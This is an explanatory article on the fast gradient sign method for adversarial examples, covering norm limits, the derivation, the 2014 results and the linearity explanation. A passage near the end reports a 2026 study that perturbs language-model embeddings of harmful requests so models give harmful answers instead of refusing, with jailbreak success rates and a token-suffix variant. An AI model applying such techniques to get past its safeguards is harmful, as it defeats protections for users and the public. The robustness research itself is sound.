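# The fast gradient sign method and the case for bounding adversarial noise in every coordinate

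## Adversarial examples and how the size of a change is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have mostly studied photographs, where an image-recognition program labels the original correctly but gives a different label to an altered copy that looks the same to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to make such copies. The method shifts every number in the input by the same small amount, up or down, whichever way increases the model's error.

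The fast gradient sign method is based on one definition of a small change, in which no number in the input may move by more than a fixed limit, ε (epsilon), but all of them may move at once. Other measures of size are also used, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure.

### The classifier, the loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns a score for each class it can recognise. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, becomes a vector of 784 brightness values. A colour image needs three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each value is one coordinate of the input.

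Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function $F$ from $n$ coordinates to $m$ outputs, one per class. A neural network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and then applies the softmax function, which turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

With three classes and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

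The outputs also depend on the network's weights, θ, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce the average loss. The loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, is a number that measures how badly the output for input $x$ fits the correct label $y$. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, this loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

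An attack uses the same function and varies the other argument. In the lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation η, a vector to add to the input, that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\eta \in \Delta} J(\theta, x + \eta, y)$$

Here Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Without some restriction, the problem is trivial, since the attacker could swap in a different picture.

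To find a good η, the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with the input. Each entry of the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, is the rate at which the loss changes as one coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose a model has two input pixels, both with brightness 0.5, and assigns the correct class a probability of $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where σ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ and the weights $w$ are (2, −1). Then $p$ is 0.62, the loss is 0.474, and the input gradient is $-(1-p)w$, or (−0.755, 0.378). Darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. If the first pixel is darkened by 0.1, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.076, and the actual rise is 0.080. They differ because the gradient gives the slope at one point, and the slope changes as the input moves.

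Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through each layer and then to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass give every entry of this gradient. Estimating it by changing the 784 pixels of a digit image one at a time would take 784 extra runs of the network and be less accurate.

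### Evasion attacks before 2014

Spammers and others were fooling classifiers well before deep networks came into wide use. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which each feature of a message that the adversary changes has a cost. A message altered so much that it no longer sells the product is useless to a spammer. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately. The adversary knew the filter completely and looked for the lowest-cost set of changes that would push the total below the filter's threshold. It made those changes only if they cost less than a delivered message would earn.

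In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) count this as its first work, although NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. For some years after that first work, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool than linear ones. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, whose most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli attribute this result to the strategy, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for a nonlinear one.

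The better strategy was to follow the gradient. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack on classifiers that compute a number $g(x)$, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attack starts from a malicious file and takes a small step in the direction that lowers $g$. If the result is farther from the original than a set maximum distance, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this process until $g$ stops falling.

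For the PDF files, the features were counts of about 100 keywords. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was enough to defeat a linear support vector machine, then a standard classifier, almost every time. Far from the boundary between the classes, the output of neural networks was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. This made the networks seem much more robust at first. The attack made progress again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards regions full of legitimate files.

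Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what image networks had learned, not studying attacks. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the structure of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

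Their method looks for the image $x'$ closest to the original that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class ℓ, with every pixel kept in its valid range of 0 to 1. A requirement that the label be ℓ is hard to optimise, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. As Carlini and Wagner restate it, the method solves a softer problem:

$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; c\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + J(\theta, x', \ell)$$

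The first term is the squared distance from the original, and the second is the loss measured against the wrong label ℓ, so lowering it makes the classifier more likely to assign ℓ to the image. The constant $c$ weights the distance term. If $c$ is too high, the image stays where it is and keeps its correct label; if it is too low, the label changes but the image moves farther than necessary. The method therefore tries a series of values and looks for the one that gives the closest image classified as ℓ.

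For each value of $c$, the method runs L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the function curves and chooses its steps from that estimate. Each run computes many gradients, and each image needs several runs. Goodfellow and colleagues, whose method needs only one gradient, say this amount of computation had made training networks on adversarial examples impractical.

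The two discoveries of 2013 also posed the problem differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a given outcome, whereas Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and did as much damage as they could within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that the second form is the right one for judging security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at an input that barely crosses the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method also works within a fixed limit, so it needs a way to measure the size of a change.

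### Four measures of the same change

Dalvi and colleagues charged a price per feature, Biggio and colleagues added up the changes, and Szegedy and colleagues used ordinary straight-line distance. The last two are norms, functions that give a vector a single length. Most of those in this literature belong to one family:

$$\lVert \eta \rVert_p = \left( |\eta_1|^p + \dots + |\eta_n|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

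Setting $p$ to 1 gives the l1 norm, and setting it to 2 gives the l2 norm. As $p$ grows, the largest entry in absolute value has more influence on the result, and in the limit only that entry matters. This limit is the l-infinity norm, or max norm. The l0 "norm" counts the coordinates that change. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but leaves this count unchanged.

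An example image has four pixels with brightnesses 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Change A brightens the first pixel by 0.4 and leaves the rest unchanged. Change B changes every pixel's brightness by 0.1, two up and two down.

| Measure | Definition | Change A: (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | Change B: (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of coordinates that change | 1 | 4 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
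| l2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| max norm | largest absolute change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A is the smaller change by the l0 count, the two are equal by the l1 norm, and B is smaller by the l2 and max norms. The measures can differ more when an image has more pixels. The colour images in CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 coordinates. Changing every coordinate by 0.03 gives a max norm of 0.03 and an l2 norm of 0.03 × √3072, or 1.66. Switching one colour value in one pixel from fully off to fully on gives a max norm and an l2 norm of 1. An l2 limit of 1 therefore allows the single switch but rules out the faint change to the whole image, while a max-norm limit of 0.03 does the opposite.

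The choice of limit also affects how an attack changes an image. Biggio and Roli describe attacks under l2 and max-norm limits as dense, because they change every pixel slightly and look like a faint blur. They describe attacks under an l1 limit as sparse, because they change scattered pixels strongly and look like salt-and-pepper noise.

Under a max-norm limit, the permitted inputs form a box. With ε at 0.1, the first pixel of the small image may take any value from 0.1 to 0.3, the second any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and so on, regardless of the other pixels' values. Change B moves the image to a corner of this box. Under an l2 limit, the permitted inputs form a ball, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

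Papers may calculate the size of a change differently, even when they use a familiar norm. Carlini and Wagner count pixels for l0, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once. The "distortion" in the paper by Szegedy and colleagues is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the l2 norm divided by √n. For change B, the distortion is 0.1, while the l2 norm is 0.2.

### The scale of ε

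The meaning of a value of ε depends on the scale of the inputs. Image files usually store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A common limit for colour images is 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 0.031, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Applying a limit of 0.031 to pixels on the 0 to 255 scale would allow a change of only about a thirtieth of one step, which rounding to whole numbers would erase.

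Many networks take inputs that have been standardised by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, $s$. A perturbation is the difference between two inputs, so the average cancels and the perturbation is only divided by $s$. If $s$ is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, 8/255 becomes 0.125, and if $s$ is 0.5 it becomes 0.063. Programs often standardise red, green and blue separately, each with its own $s$, so one limit in pixel units becomes three slightly different limits in standardised units. The l1 and l2 norms convert by the same factors when $s$ is the same for every coordinate. In an experiment on MNIST digits, for example, Biggio and colleagues set an l1 limit of 5000/255, or 19.6 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is 5,000 grey levels in total and an average of 6.4 for each of the 784 pixels.

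The original paper on the fast gradient sign method uses three different scales for ε. For MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, which is about 64 grey levels and plainly visible. Their best-known demonstration, on the image network GoogLeNet, used 0.007, which is one grey level on that network's input scale. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, after preprocessing that left the data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If that preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels, and the raw values had a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 0.1 would be about 13 grey levels.

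### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The norm and ε set only how far the attacker can move an input. The usual assumption about knowledge is white-box access, meaning the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a defence without a stated threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They formally define $x'$ as an adversarial example for $x$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and its distance from $x$ is at most ε. They note that this definition assumes that changes that are small by the chosen measure do not alter the input's true class. If such a change did turn a 3 into a 7, a model that still answered "3" would be wrong but would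 count as robust under the definition.

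## How the fast gradient sign method works

Finding the worst perturbation in the max-norm box is hard for a neural network, because the loss is a complicated function of thousands of coordinates. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead replaces the loss with a linear approximation, for which the worst perturbation has a one-line formula.

### Deriving the step

Let $g$ be the input gradient $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ at the original input. For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately

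$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \eta, \qquad g \cdot \eta = g_1\eta_1 + \dots + g_n\eta_n$$

The first term does not depend on η, so the attacker only has to make the dot product as large as possible while keeping every $\eta_i$ between −ε and ε. Each $\eta_i$ appears in one term of the sum, and the limit on it does not depend on the other coordinates. The attacker can therefore choose each coordinate separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_i = \varepsilon$, and if $g_i$ is negative, it is −ε. Either way, the coordinate adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, which gives

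$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \eta = \varepsilon\,(|g_1| + \dots + |g_n|) = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

The predicted gain is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues stated the formula for η in a single sentence. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) spelled out the maximisation behind it in *Understanding Adversarial Training*.

Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε is 0.1. The sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and its predicted gain is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.071. The third coordinate moves as far as the first but contributes only a fiftieth as much to the gain.

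The sign step's predicted gain of 0.071 is larger than that of a step along the gradient itself, once that step is made to fit inside the box. A gradient step with the same straight-line length as the sign step, 0.173, is about (0.161, −0.064, 0.003). Its predicted gain is about 0.093, but it moves the first coordinate by 0.161, which is outside the box. Shrinking the whole step until it fits reduces the gain to 0.058, and cutting only the first coordinate back to 0.1 reduces it to 0.063.

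These figures all come from the linear approximation. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that FGSM falls short of the true maximum in the box by an amount of order ε², and that the error in the predicted gain is of the same order. In the two-pixel model from the previous section, with weights (2, −1), the predicted gain is 0.113 and the actual gain is 0.124 when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0.05, they are 0.057 and 0.059, so halving ε cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof does not establish how small ε must be for the approximation to be accurate on a particular network, and at the values researchers commonly use, several smaller steps often find a higher loss than one large step.

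### Other limits and the dual norm

The sign appears in the formula because of the max-norm limit. With a different limit, the same linear approximation gives a different step. For any norm, the largest gain per unit of perturbation is the dual norm of the gradient, written with an asterisk:

$$\lVert g \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert \eta \rVert \le 1} g \cdot \eta$$

The max norm and the l1 norm are duals of each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. In general, the dual of the $l_p$ norm is the $l_{p^*}$ norm, where $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$. The table shows the best step when each norm is limited to 0.1, using the same gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01).

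| Limit on η | Best step | Predicted gain | Step in the example | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max norm | every coordinate moves by ε | ε × l1 norm of $g$ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.071 |
| l2 | along $g$, scaled to length ε | ε × l2 norm of $g$ | (0.093, −0.037, 0.002) | 0.054 |
| l1 | the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient | ε × max norm of $g$ | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.050 |

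The max-norm step gains the most here because a max-norm limit of 0.1 allows larger changes overall than an l2 or l1 limit of 0.1. The sign step has an l1 norm of 0.3, and an attacker who could put all of that into the first coordinate would gain 0.15.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived one formula that covers all three cases:

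$$\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g \rVert_{p^*}}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

As $p$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the coordinates move by more similar amounts. In the example, the first coordinate moves 50 times as far as the third when $p$ is 2, but only 3.7 times as far when $p$ is 4. In the limit, they move equally far. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without bound, and in the limit only the coordinate with the largest gradient moves.

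Lyu and colleagues also used the dual norm in training. Training a network to minimise its loss on perturbed inputs approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of the loss's input gradient. Under a max-norm limit, this penalty is the l1 norm of the gradient. They preferred the l2 version because the l1 penalty treats some directions in the input space differently from others, which they considered unnatural.

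Software does not always implement the l1 step in the table. In one version of CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, the l1 option of a multi-step attack divides the gradient by its l1 norm, so every coordinate moves in proportion to its gradient. In the example, this step would gain 0.041 instead of 0.050.

### The algorithm

To attack one input, an attacker with white-box access does the following:

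1. Run the network on the input $x$ and compute the loss for the label $y$.
2. Run backpropagation all the way to the input to get $g$.
3. Replace each entry of $g$ with 1, −1 or 0 according to its sign, multiply by ε and add the result to $x$.
4. Clip each coordinate to its valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.
5. Run the network on the new input to see whether its label has changed.

Clipping stops a pixel at 0.95 from rising above 1 when ε is 0.1. The clipped step is still optimal for the linear approximation, because the valid values within ε of a pixel form an interval and the clipped value is at one end of it. Clipping can cancel much of the attack on MNIST digits, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. A pixel at 0, for example, doesn't change if the step would darken it. The 2014 formula has no clipping step, and CleverHans clips only if the user supplies the limits. Other kinds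 of data can have more complicated rules about which values are valid. The attacks on financial models in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) include an optional step that moves an altered record back to plausible values in its original units.

The label in step 1 is normally the correct one, but CleverHans uses the network's own prediction unless the user supplies a label. This avoids "label leaking", in which a network trained on FGSM examples learns to read the correct label from the perturbation. The choice matters when the network misclassifies the original image. A step computed from the correct label makes the error worse, while a step computed from the prediction moves the image away from the wrong class and may correct the error.

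An attacker who wants a particular wrong label ℓ computes the loss for that label and steps in the direction that lowers it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, \ell))$$

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) gives both the untargeted and targeted versions for systems that recognise a radio transmitter by small irregularities in its signal. The two versions are identical when there are only two classes, but with many classes the targeted version is harder because the chosen class has to score higher than all the others.

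If a coordinate's gradient is exactly zero, changing that coordinate does not change the linear approximation of the loss. Lyu and colleagues define the sign of zero as zero, so the coordinate stays where it is. The gradient can be zero when a pixel affects only units that are switched off for that image. A very small gradient still moves the coordinate, because taking the sign removes the gradient's size. However, if a two-class model is so confident that the computer rounds its probability to 1, the whole gradient can come out as zero. FGSM then returns the original input, even if a nearby adversarial example exists.

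Computing the perturbation takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Training on FGSM examples needs a second forward and backward pass to update the weights, so Shaham and colleagues expected it to take about twice as long as ordinary training.

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence (the probability it assigned to that class). After an FGSM step with an ε of 0.007 on the network's input scale, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of signs alone "nematode", a type of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

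The attack changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. The two printed pandas are therefore identical, and an attacker who could submit only an 8-bit image file could not have made this particular change.

The panda is a single image. For smaller images, the paper gives error rates over whole test sets:

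| Dataset and input scale | Model | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | softmax regression | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Softmax regression applies the softmax function to scores that are linear in the pixels, with no layers in between. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. Maxout networks misclassified only about 1% of unaltered MNIST digits. Combining twelve of them did not help, and the error rate was 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole group.

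The MNIST perturbations are plainly visible, unlike the one added to the panda image. They show that one gradient is enough to find a damaging direction for nearly every digit, but not that an invisible change would do the same damage.

### Why the method is exact for logistic regression

For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst point in the box. Let the label $y$ be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is the margin, a number that is positive when the model is right. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin the most. The margin is linear in $x$, and for a linear function the derivation above involves no approximation. The answer is

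$$\eta = -\varepsilon\, y\, \text{sign}(w)$$

This lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. The curvature of the logarithm affects how much the loss rises but not which corner of the box is worst, so the predicted gain for the two-pixel model was slightly off even though the step was the best possible. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, proves the result with Hölder's inequality, which bounds the absolute value of the dot product of $w$ and $\eta$ by the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$ times the max norm of $\eta$.

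By the same calculation, the smallest ε that takes an input to the decision boundary is the margin divided by $\lVert w \rVert_1$. For the two-pixel model, the margin is 0.5 and the l1 norm of the weights is 3, so ε must reach 0.167. The step of 0.1 raised the loss but left the label unchanged.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits perturbed with an ε of 0.25. Guessing at random would give an error rate of about 50%, so the perturbation did far more than hide the digits: it reversed almost every answer. Since the attack is exact, no other attack in the same box could do better. The formula also gives every 3 the same perturbation and every 7 its opposite, so an attacker needs to compute it only once. (The paper's formula for the worst-case loss has a sign error when $y$ is −1.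 The correct loss is $\log(1 + e^{\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - m})$ for both classes.)

FGSM is not always exact for softmax regression with three or more classes, even though the model's raw scores are linear. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once. Suppose an image has two pixels and two wrong classes, A and B, whose raw scores are each 1 below that of the correct class. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises A by 0.3 relative to the correct class and lowers B by 0.1. Brightening the second pixel by 0.1 raises B by 0.3 and lowers A by 0.1. The gradient averages these effects over the two classes, so FGSM brightens both pixels. With an ε of 0.4, this brings each wrong class to 0.2 below the correct one, and the label does not change. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second would have put A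 0.6 above the correct class and raised the loss to 1.06 instead of 0.97.

### What taking the sign discards

The sign keeps the direction in which each coordinate should move and discards how much the coordinate matters. Under a max-norm limit this costs nothing in the linear approximation, because moving an unimportant coordinate does not use up any of the room available to an important one. It does turn the perturbation away from the gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give the cosine of the angle between them as

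$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

when no entry of the gradient is zero. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), the angle is about 40 degrees. If a gradient had many entries drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, the angle would be close to 37 degrees. It is zero only when all the entries are equal in size.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this difference in direction makes sign-based attacks inefficient. They compare steps of equal straight-line length. When a single sign step reaches a corner of the box, a gradient step of the same length would leave the box. In an attack of many small steps, however, the early steps are far from the walls, so an important coordinate can move faster than the others without breaking the limit. They therefore replaced the sign with the gradient, scaled to the same length as the sign step, and clipped any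 coordinate that left the box.

They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a limit of 16 grey levels out of 255 and ten steps per image. Both kinds of step fooled the network that supplied the gradients almost every time, but their success rates differed when the altered images were given to other networks. With gradients from Inception v3, the basic sign attack fooled the related Inception v4 on 29.4% of images and the scaled gradient on 41.9%. A second version, which tunes the scale, reached 48.7%. At the setting chosen for ordinary networks, the roughly 45% of coordinates with the smallest gradients move less at each step than they would in the sign attack.

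The advantage depends on the attack. When Cheng and colleagues added momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step, the simple scaled gradient gave no noticeable improvement and the tuned version gained only 3.3 percentage points on average. They also chose the tuned setting using the same kinds of network on which they reported results, so those gains may be somewhat overstated. The experiments support using the gradient's size in multi-step attacks on unfamiliar networks, but they do not contradict the derivation of the single sign step.

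Taking the sign can also hide what a perturbation looks like. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the sign pattern for 3s and 7s bore no recognisable relation to either digit. Lyu and colleagues used l2 steps, which preserve the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, on a different MNIST network. When they magnified the perturbations tenfold, some visibly changed one digit into another. A 2 lost its lower right corner and became a 7, and a 3 gained strokes and became an 8. The models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a sign step would give a small entry in the background the same weight as a large one on a pen stroke.

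Discarding the sizes of the gradient's entries helps an attacker who has a poor estimate of the gradient, because only the signs have to be right. A wrong sign reduces the gain by $2\varepsilon|g_i|$, which is small where the gradient is small. In the three-coordinate example, getting the third sign wrong lowers the gain from 0.071 to 0.069, while getting the first wrong lowers it to $-0.029$.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

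FGSM remains a standard first test. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, describes FGSM as one of the most widely used evasion attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses it as a foundation for testing, but generates the examples for the main experiments with a multi-step attack.

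FGSM is also still used for training because it takes little compute. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses it to train world models, networks that predict how a situation will change after an action. Training with FGSM takes twice as many backward passes as ordinary training, while a two-step attack takes three times as many and a three-step attack takes four times as many. The multi-step attacks did not consistently give better results.

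*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) removes the backward pass from the attack. Its targets are language models, which convert each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and succeeds if the model gives a harmful response.

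To prepare the attack, Ciosek and colleagues run forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts. They record the model's internal values $h$ at a middle layer and the direction of the input gradient. They then fit a linear formula, $\hat g = Ah + b$, that predicts this direction from $h$. For a new prompt, the attack runs the model only as far as that layer, computes $\hat g$ and adds $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\hat g)$ to the embeddings.

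On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, this raised the number of attempts from 5.1 to 60.5 per second. The success rate on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. Successful attacks still rose from 0.65 to 4.11 per second because attempts were much faster. On the older Llama-2-7B, the success rate fell less, from 18.6% to 15.4%.

These rates leave out the time it takes to fit the formula. In one experiment, which used the gradient without taking its sign, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks. A formula also applies to only one model and one kind of prompt. The method was much less reliable on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, where predicting the gradient cut FGSM's success rate on Qwen2.5-3B from 22% to 4%.

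An attacker who can only type text cannot change embeddings directly. For such attackers, Ciosek and colleagues used predicted gradients in an existing attack that adds a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly swaps them for better ones. The attack uses the predicted gradient only to choose which swaps to try, and it computes the true loss before accepting one. This made attempts 1.5 to 3 times as fast, with about the same success rates.

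## Why many tiny changes can add up to a large one

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, so small changes to thousands of coordinates can add up to a large change in the output. They took the success of their method as evidence for this explanation. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

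### Adding up the coordinates

Suppose a model's score is $w \cdot x$, with $n$ weights whose average absolute value is $m$. As before, the sign step shifts the score by ε times the l1 norm of the weights:

$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

The max norm of the perturbation is ε for any $n$, but the shift grows with $n$.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If ε is 0.25 and every weight is 0.05 in absolute value, each pixel shifts the score by 0.0125, and all of them together shift it by 9.8. In a logistic regression model that gave the correct class a score of 5, this attack would cut the probability of that class from 99.3% to 0.8%.

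Random noise of the same max norm barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down, the contributions of ±0.0125 mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.35. The sign step's shift is $\sqrt{n} = 28$ times as large. Only about one random pattern in 30,000 would move the score by at least 1.4 in the damaging direction, which is a seventh of the sign step's shift.

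When the weights are unequal, changes with random signs shift the weighted sum with a standard deviation of ε times the l2 norm of the weights. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the sign step's shift is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ times this standard deviation, or about 22 times for a digit image. The factor falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates.

The cancellation also explains why training on random noise gives so little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with every pixel moved randomly up or down by ε, and another on digits with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

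### Evidence that networks behave linearly

Many deep networks are built from nearly linear parts, though a whole network is not a weighted sum. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A network of these units is exactly linear within any region of the input space where the same units stay switched on. Designers choose these units because they make networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the same choice also makes them easy to mislead.

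To check whether a maxout network responds almost linearly, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy plotted its ten raw scores for an image of a 4 as they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The scores followed nearly straight lines with occasional bends, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. The label should have changed repeatedly if adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets scattered throughout the input space, as Szegedy's group had earlier suggested they might. The plot covers only one image and one direction.

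A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear. It compares the input with stored templates, and its output fades towards zero as the input moves away from them. With an ε of 0.25, FGSM made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits. The network's average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits but only 1.2% on those errors, whereas the maxout network's confidence in its errors was close to 100%.

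The RBF network got more than half the digits wrong, so it was not robust in the usual sense. Its advantage was that users could treat a low score as a warning. But it was a much weaker model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build stronger models of this kind, including deep RBF networks, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

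The models also differed on images of random noise, for which the right response is a low probability for every digit. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 98.35% of these images, softmax regression did so on 59.8%, and the RBF network never did. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, while an RBF score shrinks.

Linearity could also explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model fools another. In the 2016 lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow contrasted "excessive linearity" with overfitting as a cause of these errors. If overfitting were the cause, different networks should make different mistakes. If the networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same data, a perturbation that raises one network's loss will probably raise the others', and they should tend to choose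 the same wrong class.

To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues ran softmax regression and an RBF network on adversarial digits made for a maxout network. When both models in a pair were wrong, softmax regression chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network matched softmax regression's wrong class at a similar rate, 53.6%.

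The linear explanation predicts this gap. But 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected if guesses were spread evenly across the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network itself has a strong linear component. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so even very different classifiers would tend to confuse the same pairs. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the linear explanation does not account for every shared error.

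Goodfellow's lecture also lists decision trees among the models that adversarial examples can fool. A decision tree's output changes in steps and is flat between them, so a linear response cannot be the direct cause of adversarial examples in every kind of model.

### The effect of dimension

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that larger images are not necessarily easier to attack, because the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ can grow with $n$ just as the attack's shift εmn does. Suppose a 784-pixel image has a score of 5, and replacing each pixel with four copies leaves the weights at 0.05. The shift grows from 9.8 to 39.2, but the score grows from 5 to 20, so the attacker needs the same ε as before.

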